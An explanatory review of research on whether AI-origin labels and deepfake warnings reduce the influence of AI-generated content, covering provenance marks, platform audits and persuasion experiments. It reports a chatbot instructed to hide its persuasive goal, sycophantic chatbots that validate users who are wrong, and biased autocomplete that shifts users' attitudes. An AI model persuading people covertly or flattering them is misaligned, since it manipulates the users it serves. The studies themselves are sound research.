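# Do Disclosure Labels Neutralize the Influence of AI-Generated Content?

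## What would it mean for a label to neutralize AI-generated content?

Disclosure labels tell people that artificial intelligence (AI) made or altered what they are looking at, or that the "person" they are chatting with is a machine. Companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok attach them to posts, and legislators in California and the European Union have made some of them compulsory. The reasoning is that a picture will do less harm if viewers know it came from an image generator, because they can take that into account. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, point to an often unstated assumption in this reasoning, that people can disregard content once they know where it came from.

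The weak form of that assumption is that a label reduces the content's influence. The strong form is that a label *neutralizes* the content, so that people who see it with the label judge as if they had never seen it. A label that removes a third of a forged video's influence is worth having, but the remaining two thirds is still a lot if the video has millions of viewers.

### Marks, labels and warnings

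The word "label" covers several quite different things, some of which no human being ever sees.

A *watermark* is a signal embedded in the content itself, which software can detect but people usually cannot. Some watermarks are visible. *AI Watermarking* (2026) gives the example of Snapchat, which places a small ghost icon on images its AI generates. *Provenance data* is machine-readable information about where a file came from and how it changed, attached as signed metadata. The best-known specification comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its basic unit is the manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed assertions about a file's origin, its edits and any involvement of AI. A manifest is evidence of a file's history, but a missing one proves nothing because taking a screenshot is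 enough to remove it. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) points out, so it needs another kind of mark.

Neither sort of mark shows whether the content is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, whether the content represents events truthfully. A genuine photograph with a flawless provenance record can still have a false caption.

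An *AI-origin label* is a visible notice that AI made or altered the content, or that the user is talking to an AI. It doesn't indicate whether the content is true. A *veracity warning* is a notice that content is false or misleading, whoever made it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) call the first approach process-based and the second harm-based. The two approaches apply to different content. David Rand, a co-author, says in an MIT Sloan article that a lot of AI-generated content isn't misleading and a lot of misleading content is made without AI.

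An *intent disclosure* is a notice of what a system or its operator is trying to make the reader believe or do. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw a card with an "AI-generated" label. Another saw the same card with the chatbot's actual instructions added: the position to take, the method to use, and the order to keep its persuasive goal hidden.

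Warnings can also be specific or generic. A *specific* warning is about the item on the screen, such as a notice that the video is a deepfake (a realistic AI-made video of someone doing or saying something they never did). A *generic* warning says only that deepfakes exist or that AI can make mistakes.

### From a mark in a file to a judgement

Suppose someone posts a picture made with an image generator. Before a hidden mark in the picture can affect anyone's judgement, the generator has to write the mark and the mark has to survive the upload. The platform then has to look for that kind of mark, recognise it and display a notice. Finally, the user has to see the notice, believe it and take it into account.

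Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content, even when the company behind the AI tool marks its output. Some social media sites remove metadata during upload, according to Microsoft's report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). Watermarks are embedded in the content itself and survive more processing. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a March 2026 audit, the news outlet Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67% of what they received. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. One reason is that platforms do not all recognise the same marks. In *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, a commentary on the audit, the news metadata standards body IPTC reports that Instagram recognised images from Meta's AI that LinkedIn,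 TikTok and YouTube did not.

When a platform fails to detect the hidden mark in an AI-generated file, the viewer usually has no other sign that AI was used. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) lists the marks in files from commercial generators before upload. An image from Grok, for example, carried C2PA metadata but no visible watermark. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the labelling duties in force in the European Union since August, therefore require labels that people can perceive without special tools, so a hidden mark does not qualify.

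Content can also be labeled without carrying a mark. Platforms often ask uploaders to disclose AI use themselves, with a toggle or a form field, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes. This method depends on uploaders being honest, which is least likely when the content is meant to deceive.

Experiments on labels skip the process of getting a label to the viewer. Wittenberg and colleagues, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, put the labels on the screen themselves and then measured the effects. Their results describe labels that are displayed, and labeling has no effect on content that loses its mark before it reaches the viewer.

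### Five outcomes that studies measure

Researchers can ask whether people noticed a label, whether they believed it, how accurate they think the content is, whether their attitude or judgement changed, and what they do next, such as sharing the post. These outcomes are less closely linked than one might expect.

Getting people to notice a label is the easiest part. In the chatbot experiment, 97.8% of the participants who saw only the AI-origin label recalled it afterwards. Recall is a slightly unreliable measure, though, because 29.5% of those who had seen no label also recalled one. People can also notice a label without learning anything from it. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% knew that they had been talking to an AI.

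People can also believe a label without it measurably changing how they respond to the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. More than nine in ten of those who saw the AI label believed it. Yet the groups did not differ significantly in attitude change, in how accurate they judged the message to be, or in willingness to share it.

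The pattern was different for pictures. Wittenberg and colleagues showed people social media posts containing misleading AI-made images. An "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by a modest 0.14 standard deviations in the first experiment, but such labels had little effect across both experiments on whether people said they would engage with the post. The researchers had expected that labels might affect belief and engagement differently, because people also share things that are entertaining or close to their own lives, whatever they think of the accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) likewise reports lower perceived accuracy and limited other effects.

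Saying that labels work means little without specifying which outcome they changed. For neutralization, the outcome that matters is the attitude or judgement itself, because a person may rate a source as dubious and still be persuaded. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found something close to this in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. A warning made a fake accusation seem less reliable but only partly reduced judgements of guilt.

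### Residual influence

To find out how much of the original effect is left, one needs three groups of comparable people: one that sees the content without a label, one that sees it with the label, and one that never sees it. The third group supplies the *no-exposure baseline*. *Residual influence*, R, is then the share of the content's original effect that remains when the label is there:

R = (labelled − baseline) / (unlabelled − baseline)

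Suppose a video shows a town official confessing to a bribe, and people rate how likely he is to be guilty from 0 to 100. The average rating is 10 among people who never saw the video, 50 among those who saw it without a label, and 30 among those who saw it with a label. The video's original effect is 50 − 10 = 40 points. With the label, 30 − 10 = 20 points of that effect remain, so R = 20/40, or 50%.

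An R of 100% means the label made no difference, and an R of 0% means it neutralized the video. A negative R means people overcorrected and think better of the official than if the video had never existed. An R above 100% means the label increased the video's effect.

Now leave out the third group. The experiment still shows a drop from 50 to 30, and it is tempting to call the label a success. But the same drop is compatible with very different amounts of remaining influence:

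| No-exposure baseline | Original effect (unlabelled 50) | Effect left (labelled 30) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
| 30 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 40 | 10 | −10 | −100% |

A study without a baseline therefore cannot show neutralization, however much the label reduces the content's influence. Clark and Lewandowsky criticize earlier work on deepfake warnings for comparing only people who had a warning with people who had none. Their own baseline was a real recording in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words. Spearing and colleagues gave their baseline group a written briefing on the case and no video.

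Many persuasion studies instead measure each person's attitude before and after the message. In the chatbot experiment, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI-origin label, which would make R about 104%. This calculation assumes that people who had no conversation would not have changed their attitudes. That is plausible over a few minutes, but studies with this design don't test it, and some of the change may come from answering the same question twice.

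Even with a proper baseline, R has two limitations. When the content has hardly any effect, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors can change R greatly. R also describes a group, so it can hide differences between viewers. In the invented case, every viewer might have settled on 30, or half might have discounted the video completely and gone back to 10 while the other half stayed at 50. R is 50% either way, but in the second case the label neutralized the video for half the viewers and had no effect on the rest.

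### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the label had no effect. When the data are not surprising enough, the result is "not significant". That can happen because the label has no effect, or because the study was too small or too noisy to detect one.

Gallegos and colleagues found a difference of 0.11 points on a 100-point scale between their AI-label and no-label groups, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from −1.73 to 1.96. The messages had moved people by 9.74 points on average, so the results are compatible with a label that removed a sixth of that effect, but not with one that removed half. The researchers had planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points, and they acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller one.

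An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on the claim that an effect is negligible. Researchers decide in advance the largest effect they will treat as negligible, then run two one-sided tests, one against an effect above the upper limit and one against an effect below the lower limit. If both succeed, they may conclude that the true effect lies between the limits. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their limits at 3.7 points in either direction. They estimated the effect of the AI-origin label at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Because this interval was within the limits, they could conclude that the label made no practical difference to persuasion. The strength of that conclusion depends on the limits. Since 3.7 points is 29% of the original 12.6-point shift, the test rules out a label that removes a third of the chatbot's influence but not one that removes a tenth.

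That test compared labelled with unlabelled conversations, so it addresses whether the label had any effect. To demonstrate neutralization, researchers would have to run an equivalence test comparing people who saw the labelled content with people who never saw the content. Finding "no significant difference" between those two groups would not be enough, because almost any label would pass that test if the study had few enough participants.

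### When influence ought to vanish

R measures influence, and being influenced is not always a mistake. Whether R should be zero depends on what reason the content gives for believing something.

A confession counts as evidence because guilty people are more likely to make one than innocent people. The odds of guilt after seeing the confession are the odds before, multiplied by P(confession | guilty) / P(confession | innocent). If a forger made the video, and would have made it whatever the official had done, the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the odds should not change. Clark and Lewandowsky write that a video people know to be fake has "no evidential connection to reality", and that viewers should discount it when judging matters of fact. On the rating scales in their experiments, and in those of Spearing and colleagues, the midpoint is "impossible to say", which is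 the correct answer for someone with no other evidence. R should therefore be zero in this case.

R should be zero, at least for a viewer who is sure that the label is correct. In the example of the official, if 50 is the right judgement for someone certain that the video is real, a viewer who thinks there is an 80% chance that it is fake should arrive at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18, which is an R of 20%. Spearing and colleagues warned participants only that the content was "likely to be false", so a little remaining influence could be reasonable. Researchers have to find out whether people believed the label before calling residual influence irrational. Clark and Lewandowsky, for example, separately analysed the participants who said they knew the video was fake.

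Arguments are different because their soundness doesn't depend on who or what wrote them. A reader who has checked that the premises are true and the conclusion follows has no reason to be less persuaded on learning that the author was a machine. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that their labels may have had so little effect because factual, logical writing is credible whatever its source. Careful readers may be right to produce an R of 100% for such a message.

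Few readers check every premise, however. They take statistics and expert endorsements on trust, and to that extent an argument is testimony, so its source matters. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages before anyone read them, but AI-written text outside studies generally gets no such correction. An AI-written personal story about a patient's recovery is fabricated evidence if there was no patient, in the same way as the confession, even though it is text.

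True statements can also mislead when someone has picked them for effect. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade. They hold that covert influence is objectionable because its purpose is concealed. A label that discloses only AI origin doesn't reveal that purpose, so a reader can't tell from it whether the chatbot has left out facts on the other side.

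## Do labels weaken AI-written messages, advice and writing suggestions?

In experiments with ordinary policy messages, AI-written arguments persuade people about as well with an AI label as without one. A label can only reduce persuasion that would otherwise have happened, so Gallegos and colleagues chose four policies that Americans seldom discuss: geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes and the legal liability of social media platforms. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a message in favour of each, using evidence and expert endorsements. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label hardly changed that effect.

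Most readers of the unlabelled version had not already guessed that an AI wrote it. When asked afterwards, 31% thought the author was an AI, 39% thought it was a human, and the rest were unsure. Among people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI wrote the message (across the AI and human labels together, 92.0% believed the label). If unsure readers are counted as not believing that the author was an AI, the label changed what about 64 in every 100 readers believed about the author.

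The upper limit of the confidence interval is a 1.73-point reduction in persuasion across the whole group. If the label works only by changing beliefs about the author, it reduced persuasion by at most 1.73 / 0.64 = 2.7 points among readers whose beliefs changed, or 28% of the original shift.

Participants with the human label moved 1.04 points further than those with the AI label, a difference that could easily be chance. When the researchers excluded people who had not believed their label, the gap was 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. The second figure is less reliable because the people who doubted one label may differ from those who doubted the other. The difference was clearer among older participants, who moved 3.13 points less with the AI label than with the human label.

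Gallegos and colleagues treat the unlabelled message as the right comparison for policy, because human writing would carry no label under most proposed laws. That seems right for an anonymous post. For a chatbot that passes as a person, the better comparison is with people who believe they are dealing with a human. The label Gallegos and colleagues used credited the message to "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", which recommends the message as well as disclosing its source. A bare "AI-generated" might have reduced the message's influence more, but in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot experiment, a plain label also made no practical difference.

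Wang and colleagues tested a plainly worded label on a better sample. Their 3,861 participants came from a panel that recruits British adults at random from postal addresses, whereas many label experiments rely on people who sign up for online surveys. Each participant read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, on a page resembling the BBC News website. For half of them, the article ended with a small round "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated the article.

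The notice lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's length. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for basic income fell by 0.022 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that accuracy and interest are immediate reactions to a text, while support for a policy depends on more settled political views.

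This doesn't show that the article still influenced readers when it was labeled. Everyone in the experiment read an article, and the researchers asked about support only once, at the end, so the article may have had no influence even without a label.

The label's effect on perceived accuracy may be shrinking. Half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, which made the drop in perceived accuracy 0.160 points smaller. This implies a drop of about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The researchers had expected the explanation to make the drop larger. The study was run in mid-2024, when about half of the people who answered a question on the subject had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If unfamiliarity caused much of the drop, the same label would probably have a smaller effect now.

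### Overlooking a label and ignoring it

A label can fail because readers don't notice it, or because they notice it and are influenced anyway. A better design might solve only the first problem. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, show how hard it can be to distinguish these problems. They gave 774 German adults a short text about diets, dietary supplements or snacks. ChatGPT wrote all three texts, and a nutritional scientist checked them. About half the participants saw a note directly below the text naming ChatGPT, "an artificial intelligence", as its author.

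Of the 383 people who saw the note, only 41.5% said afterwards that the text had mentioned who wrote it, and 135 (35%) could say that it was AI. The participants had passed two attention checks and knew that they would be asked about the text. König and colleagues think that expecting questions may have led them to concentrate on the content, but also acknowledge that members of online panels may not have been paying much attention. More educated participants and those who knew more about nutrition were more likely to identify the author.

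Ratings of the texts barely differed. Average trustworthiness was 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that source information rarely affects how people evaluate a text, even when they recognise it, but the data are too weak to support this. When only 35% of a group can identify the author, any effect on those people is diluted by the other 65%. If the note had no effect on anyone who couldn't recall it, a group difference of 0.17 points would mean a difference of about 0.17 / 0.35 = 0.5 points among those who could. That would be a noticeable loss of trust, but the true effect might also be zero.

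Participants weren't assigned to notice the note about the AI source, so comparing those who noticed it with those who didn't isn't a clean test. Those who noticed it were less willing to share the text (3.34 out of 7) than those who overlooked it (3.83). But people whose text had no note scored 3.61, somewhat lower than those who overlooked one, and an unnoticed note is unlikely to have caused that difference. Some of the gap between those who noticed and those who didn't probably reflects chance, or differences between people who read such notes and people who don't.

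König and colleagues also asked participants to summarise the text in a WhatsApp message to a friend, and only 17 of the 569 who did so mentioned AI. Hedrih (2026), in *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, points out that these counts include both groups, so many of the writers had no label to mention. Even so, most people who had seen the label left it out of their messages.

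More cautious wording may not help much either. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments with AI-generated scientific information, in which the type of disclaimer had no effect on how people perceived the text and only minor effects on how they perceived its authorship.

### When the alternative is a human

A chatbot label could matter more if people would otherwise think they were talking to a person. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or held some other belief that experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief over two rounds of conversation. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and by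 5 for the other beliefs, and there was no significant difference between the AI and "expert" labels.

The deception only partly worked. In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote something that showed they thought their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The researchers also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models account for the data. It favoured the model without the label by more than 500,000 to 1, but the model with the label also included the chatbot's tone and several interactions, so the ratio doesn't measure the evidence about the label alone.

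*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment that did find a difference. The 554 participants disliked the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Some debated the theory with what they knew was an AI. Others debated it with the same AI but thought it was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A control group talked to the chatbot about the fire department. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by about 12.9 with the human label, and rose by 0.8 points in the control group. The researchers had instead expected people to be more open with a machine, because admitting a mistake to it is less embarrassing.

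Relative to the control group, the chatbot lowered belief by 13.76 points when people thought it was human and by 7.88 points when they knew it was an AI. Disclosure therefore removed about 43% of the chatbot's effect, leaving 57% as roughly the residual influence. That is a far larger reduction than in the experiments with written policy messages.

That figure depends on Ballot and colleagues' decision to exclude 87 people from the human-label group because those people doubted that their partner was human. About 180 remained. The exclusions make sense for studying people who believed the label, but the doubters may also have been harder to persuade. If they had stayed in the study and not changed their minds at all, the average drop in the human-label group would have been about 8.8 points and the gap between the labels less than 2. If they had moved as much as the AI-label group, the gap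 would have been about 4. The excluded people did not differ from the rest in initial belief, age or education, which is mildly reassuring.

| | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs under discussion | Conspiracy theories and other unfounded beliefs | COVID-19 conspiracy theories |
| Alternative to the AI label | An unspecified "expert" | A student, journalist or trainee social worker |
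| Conversation | Two rounds with GPT-4o | Three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| People who doubted the human label | Kept in the main analysis | Excluded |
| Result | No significant difference | AI label less persuasive by 5.9 points |

Ballot and colleagues suggest that the results differ because health is more personal than most topics and because people have become warier of chatbots. Their participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and those who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. But the researchers collected these ratings after the debate, so people may have called the AI biased because it had failed to convince them. The elaborate cover stories may also have mattered, since the chatbot made occasional spelling mistakes and answered slowly, and a specific person may be more believable than an "expert".

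Other research is divided too. Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper by Goel and colleagues, in which AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive when labelled as a human expert's. Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for part of the loss, according to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*. In contrast, a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and actual behaviour, but that AI was worse at changing intentions, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* The meta-analysis predates all the chatbots discussed here.

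### Telling people that the AI is against them

The clearest reduction in persuasion in a large experiment came from a warning about political bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about a belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning also described the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

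Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 points with the lighter warning and by 0.86 points with the stronger one. The stronger warning therefore reduced the chatbot's influence by 28%, with a confidence interval from 16% to 40%. About 72% of the influence remained, assuming that people who had no conversation would have kept their views. Among people who had held the misconception strongly, the share who abandoned it completely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one.

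The reduction came from the claim that the model was biased against the reader's own party. People in both partisan-warning groups changed their minds significantly less than people who read that AI models can be biased and that AI companies try to correct this, with no mention of a party. An ordinary AI-origin label doesn't claim partisan bias, so this result doesn't show that such a label would work.

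It does show that people can resist a chatbot's arguments when they have a reason to. After the stronger warning, participants wrote more during the conversation and argued back more, rather than simply ignoring the chatbot. This resistance isn't necessarily desirable. The chatbot had instructions to be truthful and was correcting misconceptions about economics, so the warning helped people hold on to them, just as effectively as it might have protected people from propaganda.

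### Writing suggestions

An autocomplete tool influences people while they are working out what to write. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants wrote short essays on topics that included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Some wrote without help, while others had an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions the researchers had biased towards one side of the issue.

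In a survey after the task, the people who had the assistant expressed attitudes closer to the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about an eighth of the scale's range. This is similar to the effect of the policy messages, although the users had only asked for help with writing. Most of them did not notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had moved.

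The researchers also warned some participants about the possible bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. A warning beforehand ought to work better, since people can view each suggestion with suspicion and ignore it, rather than having to undo a change they haven't noticed. But Scientific American reports that attitudes shifted even among participants who used none of the suggested text. Their shift is striking because that group probably included many people who disagreed with the suggestions.

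*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an earlier study in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph about whether social media is good for society. Those who had a biased AI writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say that they held the same opinion. The evidence on warnings comes from later experiments.

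Warnings about AI can work in other tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such a warning made people less likely to acquire an AI's bias. In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute, cited in the paper, people used a biased AI to help with a simulated medical diagnosis and kept making its mistakes after they stopped using it, although the criteria were clear and they could do the task well without help. Suspicion helps less with an essay on the death penalty, perhaps because people can't check the AI's answer against clear criteria as they can in the diagnosis task.

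### Advice from a flattering chatbot

AI systems often flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophantic chatbots can make people more certain that they were right in an argument with a friend or partner. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning helps. Their 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation.

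The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was an AI, not a human. The next said that it might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong. The strongest added that this behaviour has been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. Participants then rated the chatbot and said how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves.

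The banner that only disclosed the AI had no measurable effect. Both explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust. They also made the chatbot seem less objective and made people less likely to want to use it again. But neither warning reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues call this a gap between perception and influence.

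The gap between the warnings' effects on trust and on influence is less certain for some outcomes than for others. The two explicit warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, with intervals that extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. The researchers had decided in advance that an improvement of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. These estimates are also not much smaller than the 0.11 drop in trust in the chatbot's performance. The drop in trust is statistically significant and the drop in belief isn't, but that doesn't prove that the two effects differ.

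The evidence on willingness to repair the conflict is stronger. With the strongest warning, willingness changed by −0.01 standard deviations, and the interval excludes an improvement of more than 0.09. With the middle warning, the estimate was 0.06 and the upper limit 0.17, so a small benefit is possible. If warnings make people reconsider their behaviour, it seems odd that the strongest warning did no better than the milder one.

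All of the chatbots in this experiment were sycophantic, so we can't calculate what share of the flattery's influence remained after the warnings. Earlier experiments compared flattering chatbots with more neutral ones and found that flattery made people less willing to repair conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues relied on those results and tested only whether the warnings changed anything.

### Why might influence survive a label?

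One explanation is that the arguments themselves persuade people, as Gallegos and colleagues suggest for their policy messages. Boissin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their chatbot. Ji and Zhang's results also support this explanation, since strong arguments partly protected a message from the effect of its AI label. The contrast with pictures supports it too, because pictures often serve as evidence that something happened. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels on misleading AI-made images lowered belief in the images' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments, averaged across the labels they tested.

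Arguments can't be the whole explanation, though. Ballot and colleagues gave the chatbot the same instructions under both labels, and it still persuaded people much more when they thought it was human. The autocomplete results are also hard to explain this way, because participants who were shown the assistant's suggestions as static text got the same information, but their attitudes shifted less. A flattering chatbot may also offer no new evidence about who was right. A better test would vary the label and the strength of the arguments together, using some messages that readers can check and others they have to take on trust.

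Another possibility is that people already know they are dealing with AI, so the label adds nothing. This fits ordinary chatbots such as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, which nearly everyone recognised as an AI. It probably also explains why the mildest banner had no effect on users of the flattering chatbot. It does not fit the policy messages, because most people who saw them without a label did not think an AI had written them. Nor does it explain why more explicit warnings failed. Telling users that a chatbot may validate them when they are wrong gives them new information, and the drop in trust shows that some of them took it in.

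People who use writing assistants may be partly persuading themselves. Someone who accepts half a sentence has to write the other half, and may come to think of the argument as their own. Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the effect to this, because the assistant had more influence than the same suggestions in static form. But people who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted, so the effect doesn't require using the AI's words. A suggestion might still steer people by bringing one side of the issue to mind before they have decided what to say. DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts are also consistent with a link between writing and persuasion, since people who resisted the chatbot more also wrote more against it, though the experiment doesn't show whether the resistance or the writing came first.

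For the flattering chatbot, the most likely explanation may be that warnings don't make the conversation less pleasant. Neither explicit warning made people feel less understood, validated or cared for. If those feelings convince people that they were right, making the chatbot seem less trustworthy won't help much. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest this as one possibility but did not test it directly. Another is that users think flattery works on other people but not on them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change how validating the chatbot feels while keeping its advice the same. The first explanation has some precedent in older research on human flattery, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that compliments can affect people's behaviour even when they recognise them as insincere.

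## Do people disregard a video they have been told is a deepfake?

On average, people rely less on a deepfake when a warning comes before it, but they don't disregard it. A fake confession is a better test of this than a policy message, because it is evidence only if the person really said the words. Clark and Lewandowsky tested two fake confessions they had made in three preregistered experiments with 175, 275 and 223 people. In each experiment, about half of the people who saw the deepfake after a specific warning still concluded from its content that the person was guilty.

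### Two fake confessions

In the first two experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video of John Carter, a fictional local government official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The video looked like secret footage. An actor performed the scene, and the researchers used face-swapping software to replace his face with another actor's. In the third experiment, British participants watched Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confess to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. AI software generated this video from scratch after training on three minutes of footage of an actor telling an unrelated story. The researchers chose this minor moral lapse to contrast with the serious crime in the first video.

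Before watching the video, participants in the specific-warning groups read that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video" and saw a short explanation of the term. Afterwards, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime (or whether someone had seen Palmer eating a burger) from −3, "definitely not", to +3, "definitely yes". They rated whether the video was a deepfake on the same scale and explained both answers in their own words.

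In the first experiment, people who saw the deepfake with the specific warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the baseline group, who could not hear the confession. The warned group also thought him less suitable for public office. The warning therefore didn't neutralize the video, but there was no third group that saw the deepfake without a warning, so we can't tell how much the warning helped.

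The second experiment added that group. The average guilt rating was −0.29 in the baseline group, 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning and 0.62 among those who saw it with the specific warning. The residual influence was therefore:

R = (0.62 − (−0.29)) / (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 0.91 / 2.43 ≈ 37%

The warning removed nearly two thirds of the confession's effect, much more than AI-origin labels removed from the effect of written arguments. But the estimate is imprecise, because only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning and 48 were in the baseline group. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.91-point difference between these groups runs from about 0.2 to 1.6 points. Even if the 2.43 in the denominator were exact, R, the share of the effect that remained, could be anywhere from 9% to 66%.

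The written explanations give a second estimate of R. Without a warning, 86.5% of people who saw the deepfake judged Carter guilty because of what was in the video. With the specific warning, 47.1% did, compared with 10.4% in the baseline group. R is therefore (47.1 − 10.4) / (86.5 − 10.4), or 48%. The explanations also suggest that the average of 0.62 combines two groups, people who used the confession and people who didn't.

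The third experiment had no baseline group. The average rating was 1.04 for the deepfake with a warning and 2.00 for a genuine recording of the same script without one. The genuine recording is a reasonable substitute for an unwarned deepfake, because unwarned viewers in the second experiment rated the genuine and fake videos almost identically. R is 52% if people who had never seen Palmer's video would have answered "impossible to say", which is 0 on the scale. But they might well have doubted that a vegan had eaten a burger, and then R would be higher.

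### People who believed the warning

Some participants may simply not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky analysed those who said afterwards that the video was a deepfake. Many of them still relied on it:

| Experiment | Warned viewers who thought the video was fake | Their average guilt rating | Judged the person guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bribe) | 52 of 75 | 0.87 | 54% |
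| 2 (bribe, specific or generic warning) | 47 of 74 | 0.43 | 45% |
| 3 (eating meat) | 30 of 50 | 0.67 | 50% |

In the second experiment, R for these believers was 0.72 / 2.43, or 30%, not much lower than the 37% for everyone who saw the specific warning.

Clark and Lewandowsky describe these participants as knowing that the video was fake. That is too strong, because the group includes people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether it was a deepfake. An R of 30% would be reasonable for someone only 70% sure that the confession is fake.

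Doubt explains the individual answers less well. About half of the believers concluded that Carter was guilty, although they thought the only evidence against him was probably a forgery. Most officials don't take bribes, so a small chance that the confession was real shouldn't make guilt more likely than innocence. However, a participant who started at "impossible to say" on the rating scale might reasonably move to "maybe yes" because of that small chance.

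Many participants seem to have relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who thought the video was fake, only 22 gave the warning as a reason, while 32 mentioned something in the video itself, such as visual defects. In the third, 6 of 30 mentioned the warning and 24 mentioned the video. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that people may not have trusted the warning, which appeared to come from a social media platform.

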